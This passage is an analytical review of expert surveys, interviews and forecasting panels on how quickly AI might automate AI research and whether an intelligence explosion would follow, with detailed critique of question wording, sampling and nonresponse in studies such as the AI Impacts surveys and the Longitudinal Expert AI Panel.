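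The wording can easily account for the rest of the difference. The argument is only that the loop *could* make progress ten times faster, and a person can think that likely to be true without expecting it to happen. People who accept the mechanism but doubt the five years could also call the argument "broadly correct". The periods also begin at different points, one when AI does nearly all research and development and the other when it does every task. The results are therefore compatible, but the one from the feedback question is the weakest as a forecast, and reporting it as a 50% chance of an explosion would be a mistake.

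It is also consistent to think that technology will speed up before AI is vastly better than people. Millions of artificial researchers at about the human level could accelerate science even if none were a genius, and AI might be far better than people at engineering but only slightly better at nursing. The median respondent still gave a 40% chance to a very gradual takeoff, in which AI is not vastly better than people at all professions even 30 years after overtaking them at every task.

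These questions can miss much of a takeoff, though, because AI could automate AI research long before HLMI, which requires doing every physical and social task more cheaply than people. Someone might expect automated research in 2028, a tenfold acceleration in 2029 and HLMI in 2031. The most dramatic part of that takeoff would be over before the survey's two-year period began. The questions also cover only the first 2 years and the first 30 years after HLMI, so a researcher who expects an explosion after 5 years and another who expects one after 25 could both answer 5% for the short period and 90% for the long one.

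Grace and colleagues show the spread of answers to these questions only in charts, without printing the percentages. In the 2025 chart for the feedback argument, the labels pair "quite likely" with 0–20%, presumably by mistake, but the median is in the middle range either way. According to the caption, a majority considered the argument at least about as likely as not to be correct. It is equally true that a majority considered it at most about as likely as not, because the people in the middle range count towards both majorities.

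The medians barely moved in seven years, even though ChatGPT came out between the second and third waves and the forecast date for HLMI then moved 13 years earlier. Apparently many researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner without changing their minds about what would follow. But the medians may hide some changes of opinion, because people favor round numbers. If a large group answers exactly 20%, the median can stay at 20% while many others change their answers.

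Both camps of prominent figures sound too sure compared with these researchers. LeCun's flat prediction that AGI will not be an event is closer to the two-year medians than a confident prediction of an explosion would be, but the median respondent didn't rule out a sudden change. Hinton and Bengio signed a paper that says only that automated research might soon trigger an explosion, and a typical respondent in 2023 could have accepted that claim except for the word "soon".

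The survey team also asked when four occupations would be automated, and respondents put AI researcher last, after truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon. People who expect an intelligence explosion usually think AI research will be automated unusually early. The 2023 respondents apparently disagreed, but their forecast for AI researchers had moved closer. Among respondents who were asked for years, the average answer for a 50% chance of automation, with extreme answers trimmed, was about 22 years earlier than in 2022.

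Respondents also rated research labour as less important to AI progress than the theory of a software explosion requires. The team asked how much slower progress would have been over the past decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the price of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. If that is right, adding millions of artificial researchers without more chips would help less than their number suggests. This evidence is weak, because the differences between inputs were modest and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

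In 2023, 60% of respondents said progress in their area was faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first, and 17% said the opposite. But the median respondent had worked in their area for only five years, and more money and chips could explain the acceleration without any contribution from AI.

### How much the wording matters

The survey's dates depend heavily on how the team asked for them. The 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. The gap was more than 60 years in every wave, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do all tasks should be able to do all occupations.

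| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, all tasks | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance, all tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance, all occupations | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, all occupations | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Nobody knows what causes the gap. Grace and colleagues mention several possibilities:

- The question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations did not.
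- Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to consider four particular ones and name another that would be among the last to go. Thinking about a surgeon or a chief executive may make full automation seem further away.
- Some people may have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations, or they may have answered when employers would adopt the machines, although the question asked only when it would be feasible.

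The team also varied how people expressed their uncertainty. Half of them received fixed probabilities and gave the years, such as how long until there is a 50% chance. The others received fixed years and gave the probabilities, estimating how likely it is within 10, 20 or 40 years. For all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) in the first group and 34 years away (2057) in the second. The published 2047 combines the two groups, and Grace and colleagues don't know which version of the question is more accurate.

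In a third method, the team asked each respondent how far AI had come towards human level in their own area since they started working in it, then extended that rate into the future. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. When asked directly, respondents put an even chance of machines doing all tasks 24 years away, and an even chance of machines doing all occupations 93 years away.

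Differences this large suggest that many respondents have no settled forecast and form one when they read the question. Comparisons over time are more reliable because the wording stayed the same. Even the version of the question that produced later dates had a figure of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022, so forecasts did move earlier.

The survey included no such test for takeoff speed. Its questions about what happens after HLMI fixed the periods at 2 and 30 years and asked for probabilities, a format that produces later forecasts when the questions are about dates. If the same thing happens here, respondents would describe a faster takeoff than the 20% and 80% suggest if they were asked how many years after HLMI they expect an even chance of dramatic acceleration. The size of the difference is unknown, but a factor of two would not be unusual for this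 survey.

Adamczewski proposes combining the forecasts for tasks and occupations into one, which gives a median of 2073. In that analysis, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. This range is more informative than any single date. Yet only 10% of those asked said they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, which is rather surprising and suggests that many researchers don't realise how divided their profession is.

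### Who answered

Since 85% of the people contacted in 2023 didn't respond, the results would be misleading if those people held different views. The team tried to prevent this with a vague invitation, which described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, although it did name some of the organisers and link to earlier waves. Of those who responded, 95% finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The question people skipped most often, with 90% answering, was about when AI researchers' own work would become automatable.

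The team also looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. The team found that most such characteristics were not associated with different forecasts for HLMI, but the region where people had studied was. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Because people in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, a perfectly balanced sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

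Highly cited respondents did not have significantly different timelines from little-cited ones, which matters for the comparison with famous scientists. If scientific standing by itself led people to expect AI sooner, these groups should have shown some sign of it. But each group had only 53 to 63 members, and a researcher with a thousand citations is still much less prominent than Hinton. The team reports no comparison by citation count for takeoff speed.

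These checks can detect a shortage of women or industry researchers, but not a shortage of people who find the whole subject silly. Two men of the same age, from the same country and with the same number of citations may look identical in the team's data, even if one of them deleted the email because he was tired of hearing about superintelligence. If half of the respondents hold some view and 85% of the population did not respond, the true share could in principle be anything from 7.5% to 92.5%. Nobody believes the nonrespondents are that lopsided, but comparing their citation counts cannot rule it out.

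AI Impacts has good evidence that worried people did not create its extinction figure. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, although 1,113 people had thought about the subject either "a great deal" or "a lot". Among respondents who had thought about it little or very little, the median probability of human extinction or a similar catastrophe was 5%, the same as for everyone. AI Impacts does not report the same check for the intelligence explosion questions, and with only about 300 answers to each, the subgroups would be small.

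The team could also reach people only through their publications, so it never invited company researchers whose work stays inside the company. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. People who think AI will never amount to much are less likely to become AI researchers, and no comparison among AI researchers would reveal that.

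### Müller and Bostrom and other surveys

Müller and Bostrom asked more directly about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence in an older survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They asked four groups to suppose that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of that point, and within 30 years.

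| Group | Answered | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
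| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

Müller and Bostrom summarise the result by saying that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI. The overall median probability for this was 75%, but the median among the most-cited authors was 50%. The overall figure is higher than the median of three of the four groups because 42% of the answers came from people at the conferences on artificial general intelligence, who also had the highest response rate. These people had chosen to attend an event about building human-level AI, which Müller and Bostrom had hosted. The overall median therefore depends on who responded, and the rows for the separate groups are more useful than the total.

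All four groups nevertheless gave low probabilities for the first two years, between 5% and 15%. The later surveys by Grace and colleagues asked a much broader group of researchers a similar question and found a median of 10%. The two questions have slightly different start and end points. Müller and Bostrom start from machines that match typical people in most professions and end with machines that greatly surpass everyone in most professions. The later surveys start from machines that are already better than people at every task and end with machines that are vastly better at all professions. Still, in surveys of different people by different organisers over more than a decade, the median researcher consistently thought a jump to superintelligence within two years was unlikely but possible.

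Müller and Bostrom also published a numerical measure of disagreement, which the later papers leave out. On the 30-year question, the standard deviation was 35 percentage points. It would have been about 29 if the answers had been spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so many respondents must have answered near one end or the other. On the two-year question, the average was 19%, almost twice the median, which means that a minority gave a fast takeoff a much higher chance than the other respondents did. Someone who warns of a sudden jump shares that minority's view.

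Other large surveys add little about speed. In 2019, 524 of 2,652 authors at the same two conferences responded to a survey by Zhang and colleagues, but many of the questions were reworded, so the results are hard to compare with the other waves. O'Donovan and colleagues had 53% more respondents in 2025 than Grace's team had in 2023, but a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts, which has an interest in showing that its own methods are better.

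*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in the most recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35% of the researchers surveyed by Grace's team said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% said faster progress would. The questions were worded too differently to show that opinion has shifted. Researchers who want slower progress also do not necessarily expect a fast takeoff, since they may be worried about jobs, misinformation or the concentration of power.

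## Interviews and surveys of insiders

Grace's survey mostly collected numbers without reasons. Interviewers spend up to an hour with each person and can ask for their reasons, but they talk to far fewer people. They can also reach the company staff whom the large surveys miss.

### The 25 interviews by Field and colleagues

The fullest set of interviews on the subject comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025 they spoke with 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had left one. Nine were academics, five of them PhD students, and the other five worked at large technology firms, a startup and nonprofits. They came to the study by three routes:

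- Seven had written papers that turned up in searches for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion".
- Eight came from conference workshops on related topics, including one on models that improve themselves without human supervision.
- Ten came through professional contacts or on the recommendation of earlier participants, whom the interviewers had asked for people with a different angle. Many of the contacts dated from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study.

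People who publish on recursive self-improvement usually think the idea is worth taking seriously, or at least worth refuting. But asking for people who disagree brings in more dissenters than a random sample would. These biases skew the results in different directions, and nobody can say which is stronger.

Field and colleagues print two versions of the definition they gave participants. One refers to exponential growth and the other to explosive growth "beyond our comprehension", so a researcher who expects AI to improve at a steady exponential rate for decades could accept the first and reject the second. Their definition of automated AI research was even looser. It covered any system able to "meaningfully contribute" to the development of frontier models, which arguably already included coding assistants.

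Field devised the answer categories alone, and no second reader checked them. To chart who held which position, the team had Claude, Anthropic's model, classify the anonymised transcripts one at a time, with the option of answering that it was unsure. The counts therefore depend on one person's reading of long conversations, and partly on a model made by a company whose staff took part. The counts are also sometimes inconsistent. All but one participant accept that AI could come to improve itself in one passage, but two clearly dismiss the idea in another.

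Twenty of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, yet 16 voiced technical doubts about explosive growth. At least 11 people therefore did both.

That combination is reasonable, because a researcher who gives an explosion a 10% chance can still rank it above every other risk. The most common worries also didn't require an explosion. Eighteen participants thought automated research would amplify other dangers from AI, and 17 feared that regulation and human understanding would fall behind. Both could happen if progress only doubled in speed. The questions may also have raised the number of doubters. The interviewers asked "Do you expect this dynamic? Are you skeptical of parts?", and few researchers would report no doubts when asked that.

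Field (2026) looks back on the interviews a year later in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* and traces the dispute to the word "recursive". Participants accepted that AI can help improve AI, but disagreed about whether the improvements would compound into a runaway process, and how soon.

Their reasons are more informative than the counts:

- Fifteen separated having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to find the ideas harder. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas models tend to learn what is typical of their data.
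- Two thought that AI would have no trouble producing ideas, and that the difficulty would lie in telling good ones from bad.
- Eleven brought up computing power. Some of them considered it an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others saw a physical limit to explosive growth.
- A company researcher described a threshold at which models can evaluate their own answers. Past it, human time would no longer hold back progress.

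Outsiders can check reasons like these against later events. One participant from a large technology firm said that an explosion would look closer once models got better at judging research ideas, especially in areas they had not trained on. A year later, Chan and colleagues wrote that in some situations AI systems are better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work out. That partly meets the participant's test, though we cannot tell from the interviews whether the participant has since changed their mind.

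The proportions deserve much less weight. Even in a random sample, 20 out of 25 would be consistent with anywhere from about 60% to 90% of the wider group, and this sample wasn't random. Field and colleagues make no claim about consensus among AI researchers. It would therefore be wrong to report that 80% of AI researchers see automated research as one of the gravest risks, or that 64% doubt an explosion.

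### Company staff and academics

Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. The academics' views varied more, and several thought the field still needed a conceptual breakthrough. Across all groups, 12 of the 21 people Field counts as having a clear position expected current trends to be enough. The subject also seemed more normal to the company researchers, who all reported regular discussions of it at work. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all.

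Company researchers and academics did not divide cleanly. One company researcher objected to the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected gradual, observable change, while a professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Company staff and professors co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a larger recruited group, found little difference between its groups of experts. The interviews included only seven current company employees and nine academics, so the gap could have looked much wider or narrower if a few different people had agreed to take part.

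Participants offered four explanations for it, and they have very different implications for whom to believe.

Company researchers favoured direct experience as the explanation. A former employee said that people inside the companies had watched AI improve for years and had seen arguments against further progress fail one after another. Insiders also know things that outsiders don't. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop where a company employee told the others that he had used internal tools to generate around a thousand new environments for training future models. Such testimony may become more important, because companies may keep models capable of AI research to themselves. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed this question, ten expected them to do so and only four expected a public release.

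But insiders' experience is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up their work. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew that developers in an earlier METR experiment had overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey has its own selection problem, but it gives good reason to discount an insider's feeling that research is now five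 times faster. Insiders may still be the best source on which tasks AI has taken over and where it keeps failing.

Sceptics preferred to explain the divide by incentives, arguing that companies answer to investors and that exaggeration helps them raise money. This objection is stronger against press releases than against the interviews, because participants spoke anonymously and had little to gain by promoting their employer, though they may still have come to believe what everyone around them repeats.

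Professional stigma would distort stated opinion on the other side. One PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics might fear for their funding. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. If these interviewees are right, some academics are more open to the idea of an intelligence explosion than they admit.

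The last explanation is that researchers who already expect rapid progress leave universities for employers who share their expectations and pay very high salaries. If so, working at a company didn't cause the belief, and its popularity among employees is no extra evidence that it is true.

Following people as they change jobs could help separate these causes. If experience matters most, employees should keep their views after they leave, and if incentives matter most, their views should soften. The four former employees in the study held mixed views about the path to automated research, but four people are too few to settle the question. "Company staff" may also be too broad a category, given how unevenly employees of different companies signed "Pacing the Frontier".

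More data may not settle the argument either. According to Toner and colleagues, workshop participants with strong views tended to fall into two groups. One expected rapid progress to extremely capable systems, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important things. Each group could explain evidence that seemed to contradict its view. When a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, those who expect slow progress see a lack of general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress see poor software that somebody will soon fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, the fast-progress group sees AI speeding up its own development, while the slow-progress group answers that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check.

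Toner and colleagues also raise the possibility that people might keep discovering new kinds of work that progress requires and AI cannot yet do, which doesn't fit either camp's view well. Research could then become very fast without ever being fully automated. Even so, the participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one.

### Two smaller studies of bottlenecks

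For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), David Owen of Epoch AI asked eight researchers from industry, universities and nonprofits how they spend their time and how much of their work AI might take over within five years. All eight expected AI to make the most difference in engineering tasks such as writing and debugging code. Their descriptions suggested that thinking up hypotheses takes relatively little time but is just as important.

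The participants disagreed about the pace of automation. Two predicted that AI agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions, which could cover half or more of their current work. Two others expected only modest help, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four expected better assistants but little full automation. The obstacles participants named were unreliability, weak open-ended planning, trouble using long documents, shallow reasoning and a lack of novelty.

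Only two of the five years have passed, and the two optimists already look closer to the truth about engineering, judging by the share of work that Anthropic's models now complete with only high-level supervision. But some of the obstacles remain. Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

Faster engineering doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), the longer version of the study, leaves open how automating individual tasks would affect whole projects, because computing power may run short and extra output may bring diminishing returns.

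For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former company researchers in March 2024. They asked the five to imagine that 30 AI copies replace each employee of a company and that each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person. The company would then have 900 times as much labour, but its computing power for experiments would grow only as fast as before. They asked how long a given amount of progress would take under these conditions.

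| Researcher | Progress at the usual pace | Time needed in the scenario | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 times |
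| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

Even the most optimistic of the five thought that 900 times as much labour would make progress only 20 times faster, and most gave far lower figures. Their main reason was that experiments take time to run on a limited number of chips. One researcher doubted that huge numbers of small experiments could replace large ones. For instance, training with human feedback works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested it only on small models might have abandoned it.

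The answers also imply different shapes of takeoff. Researcher 4 expects a burst, with the first three years' worth of progress arriving in under four months and the next seven years' worth taking about three years. Researcher 1 expects a modest speed-up that slowly grows. The five disagreed even more on some details. One thought allocating staff and chips better would speed up a project by 5%, while another thought it would make the project 10 to 100 times faster.

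These figures describe the first jump in speed better than they describe an intelligence explosion. The scenario gave the copies the same abilities as the staff they replaced and left out the second half of the feedback loop, in which the copies improve as AI advances. If the copies also became better researchers, the speed-ups could be larger. Forethought found the five interviewees through existing professional networks and warns that they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Even so, most of them named computing power as the main constraint.

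Computing power comes up in all three interview studies, which is decent evidence that the people who run experiments expect it to matter. This evidence is slightly weaker than three independent confirmations, because the participants were anonymous and the same researcher could have taken part in more than one study.

### The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures working on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed the people due to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of the answers lay between 2031 and 2036. AGI meant AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers had adopted it. Forty-eight respondents also gave a year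 for a 25% chance, and the median was 2030.

The survey measures timelines, not takeoff speed. Its definition of AGI, like that of HLMI, includes physical work, so here too an intelligence explosion could begin before the forecast date. One respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier if the definition had covered only computer jobs.

The 59 respondents also don't represent AI researchers in general. The organisers invited people who had chosen to spend their careers preventing an AI catastrophe, and people who think AGI is distant or harmless have little reason to make that choice. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Critics within AI safety also complained that the guest list favoured one circle of like-minded people.

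Grace's team found a date of 2047 for machines doing every task, but it collected its answers more than two years earlier, from a different kind of respondent, and doing 90% of jobs is easier than doing every task. The 14-year gap between 2033 and 2047 therefore doesn't measure how much sooner those who have studied the danger most closely expect AGI. The 59 answers behind the 2033 date also probably contain less evidence than 59 independent answers would. Half of them fall within a five-year range, which, on something so uncertain, suggests that the respondents have read the same arguments and talked to one another.

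## Recruited panels of experts and superforecasters

Recruited panels are meant to help show who tends to be right. Interviews bring out people's reasons and large surveys show how common a view is, but neither helps much with this. Panel organisers choose the participants, ask precise questions whose answers can later be checked against events, and return to the same people repeatedly.

### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

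The main panel of this kind for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its design and its first three rounds of questions, or waves. It started with 339 experts. The organisers wanted the people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they drew up lists in four fields:

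- Computer scientists who had written heavily cited work on AI or top-rated papers at leading conferences.
- Economists, including authors of much-cited papers on AI and technology.
- Industry professionals who had contributed to frontier models or worked for well-funded AI companies.
- Research staff at institutions that lead the debate on AI policy.

The four lists held about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people completed at least one survey. Policy researchers were the easiest to recruit (96 of 881) and industry professionals the hardest (57 of 1,640). The institute found others through TIME magazine's lists of influential people in AI and recommendations from people it had already invited. When it sorted the 339 panelists by their current jobs, 119 worked in policy and 76 were computer scientists, so the panel's "median expert" is not the median AI researcher, whom Grace's team was trying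 to find.

Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers so that the respondents matched the people on the original lists in observable characteristics such as field and seniority. This didn't change the main conclusions. But reweighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as interest in the future of AI, which is presumably high among people who agree to answer questions about it every month for three years.

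About 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament was about geopolitics, so their skill may not carry over to AI.

Most LEAP questions ask for a range as well as a best guess. The median expert's best guess was that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, with a three-in-four chance that the figure would be at least 9%. Collecting several estimates from each person lets the institute separate each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement among experts, which each account for about half of the total variation. On some questions, experts disagree widely. A quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in at least half of the revenue from newly approved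 American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than a tenth.

Participants also explain their answers in writing and earn more if their forecasts turn out to be accurate, under a scoring rule that rewards honesty. In the simplest such rule, the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so has an expected penalty of 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% raises it to 0.30.

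The median expert spent 44 minutes on each wave of LEAP and the median superforecaster spent 90, while a typical respondent to the AI Impacts survey spent about 16. LEAP answers are therefore probably more considered, at least on questions that resolve soon. Payment for accuracy gives people little reason to think hard about forecasts for 2100.

### Company leaders and the "rapid" scenario

Murphy and colleagues compare their panel with the heads of AI companies, who predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. They conclude that the median expert expects much slower progress than these leaders do. For example, Dario Amodei had suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, but the median expert expected white-collar employment to be 2% higher in 2030 than in 2025.

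The gap is real, but the comparison is rather imprecise. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis spoke of AGI in five to ten years, which doesn't fit the range of dates. Employment also depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI, so someone could agree with Amodei about the technology and still expect few job losses by 2030. Rejecting the leaders' timelines also doesn't require believing in a slow takeoff.

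The panel's most quoted result about the pace of progress comes from a question with three scenarios for the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, summarise them as follows:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can handle almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
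- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and artificial researchers can compress years of research into months or even days.

The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, which the experts had not been asked to estimate.

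A forecaster's estimate of the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" doesn't reveal how likely she thinks rapid progress is. Suppose she gives it a 25% chance, and thinks 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% would choose it even if it didn't. Her expected share is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10%, or 27.5%. A second forecaster would give the same answer if he were certain that progress will be moderate but expected 27.5% of the panel to exaggerate and call it rapid. A third might share all the first forecaster's beliefs but report the most likely share, which is 10%, instead of the expected share.

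Readers pointed out the mistake online, and the institute corrected its paper and its announcement. In the corrected text, the average expert predicts that 23% of LEAP panellists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. Uncorrected copies of the paper still circulate, so the "23% chance" will probably keep appearing.

The odd wording was a sensible way to let the institute score and pay forecasters by counting votes, since nobody can objectively establish which of three long scenarios has come true. But it confused both the participants and the people reporting the results. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted that he had answered as if the question were about his own probability. The published average therefore mixes answers to two different questions in unknown proportions.

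The question also had no "none of these" option, so people who expected AI to stall had to choose the slow scenario, which already includes household robots that can unload a dishwasher. People who expected AI to exceed the rapid scenario had to choose "rapid". The result is reasonable evidence that most of the panel did not expect superhuman AI by 2030, but it can't support a precise probability. It also doesn't show what the experts think about takeoff speed, because AI could reach the level of the rapid scenario through years of steady progress.

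### The forecasts of spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute first asked about AGI in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.

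They then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it would. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, and so leave out the 20% chance that it does not. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the overall chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.) AI safety leaders surveyed two months earlier gave a median of 2033, for a definition that included physical work. Both groups were judging the same technology at almost the same time, so the gap of more than twenty years must come mostly from who they are and how they think, and partly from the definitions. LEAP's definition, for example, excludes a system that a company keeps for its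 own research.

The panel now expects AI to have a somewhat larger impact than it did when it started. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, participants estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are a 7 on this scale, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among the people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three quarters of participants changed their estimate by no more than one point. The experts now give AI a 24% chance of being comparable to agriculture and an 11% chance of being comparable to the rise of humans.

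Another question from the same wave better shows how the panel expects progress to unfold. METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, where length is the time a task takes a human expert. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert gave models only an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes about one and a quarter doublings, so each doubling after 2026 would take more than two years.

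Together, these answers imply that progress slows abruptly after 2026, the opposite of a takeoff. Few experts probably noticed this, since they answered the two questions separately. They may have continued the trend for a few months, then picked a year that sounded comfortable for the longer forecast. The superforecasters' median year was 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown. The year-end forecast already looked low before the survey closed, when METR measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

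The institute also asked when the rapid scenario would arrive, but left the answers out of its published highlights. Those answers would be useful because the experts gave dates for AGI in the same survey, and the time between the two would be a rough forecast of takeoff speed.

### The pilot study of acceleration

LEAP has asked about self-improving AI only indirectly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that LEAP devoted its fourth wave, in late 2025, to the idea that automated research could cause an explosion of capabilities, but the questions the report highlights concern coding benchmarks, hiring, company valuations and data centres. The median expert expected AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million. Someone who expected automated researchers to replace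 most of the staff by then would probably have given a much higher figure, but so would someone who expected a stock market bubble.

A much smaller pilot study in 2025 was about acceleration itself. METR and the institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers at AI research by 2027. They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

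The participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be three times the earlier average rate.

This is a demanding test because the growth compounds. Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, with computing power growing fourfold and algorithms becoming 2.5 times as efficient. Three years' progress in one year would mean thousandfold growth. If computing power still grew only fourfold, algorithms would have to become 250 times as efficient in that year, which is about six years of improvement at the old rate. Both groups in the pilot thought a large acceleration in computing power was unlikely, and that improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely to speed up.

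| Forecast | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI does better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Extreme events in society, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year | Over 18% for each event | Under 0.5% for each event |

The second row is the closest any of these groups has come to directly forecasting takeoff speed. Even if AI outperformed people on month-long research projects, the median forecast in both groups was about a one in five chance of a threefold acceleration. METR emphasises that this assumption brings the two groups close to agreement and more than doubles the superforecasters' estimate.

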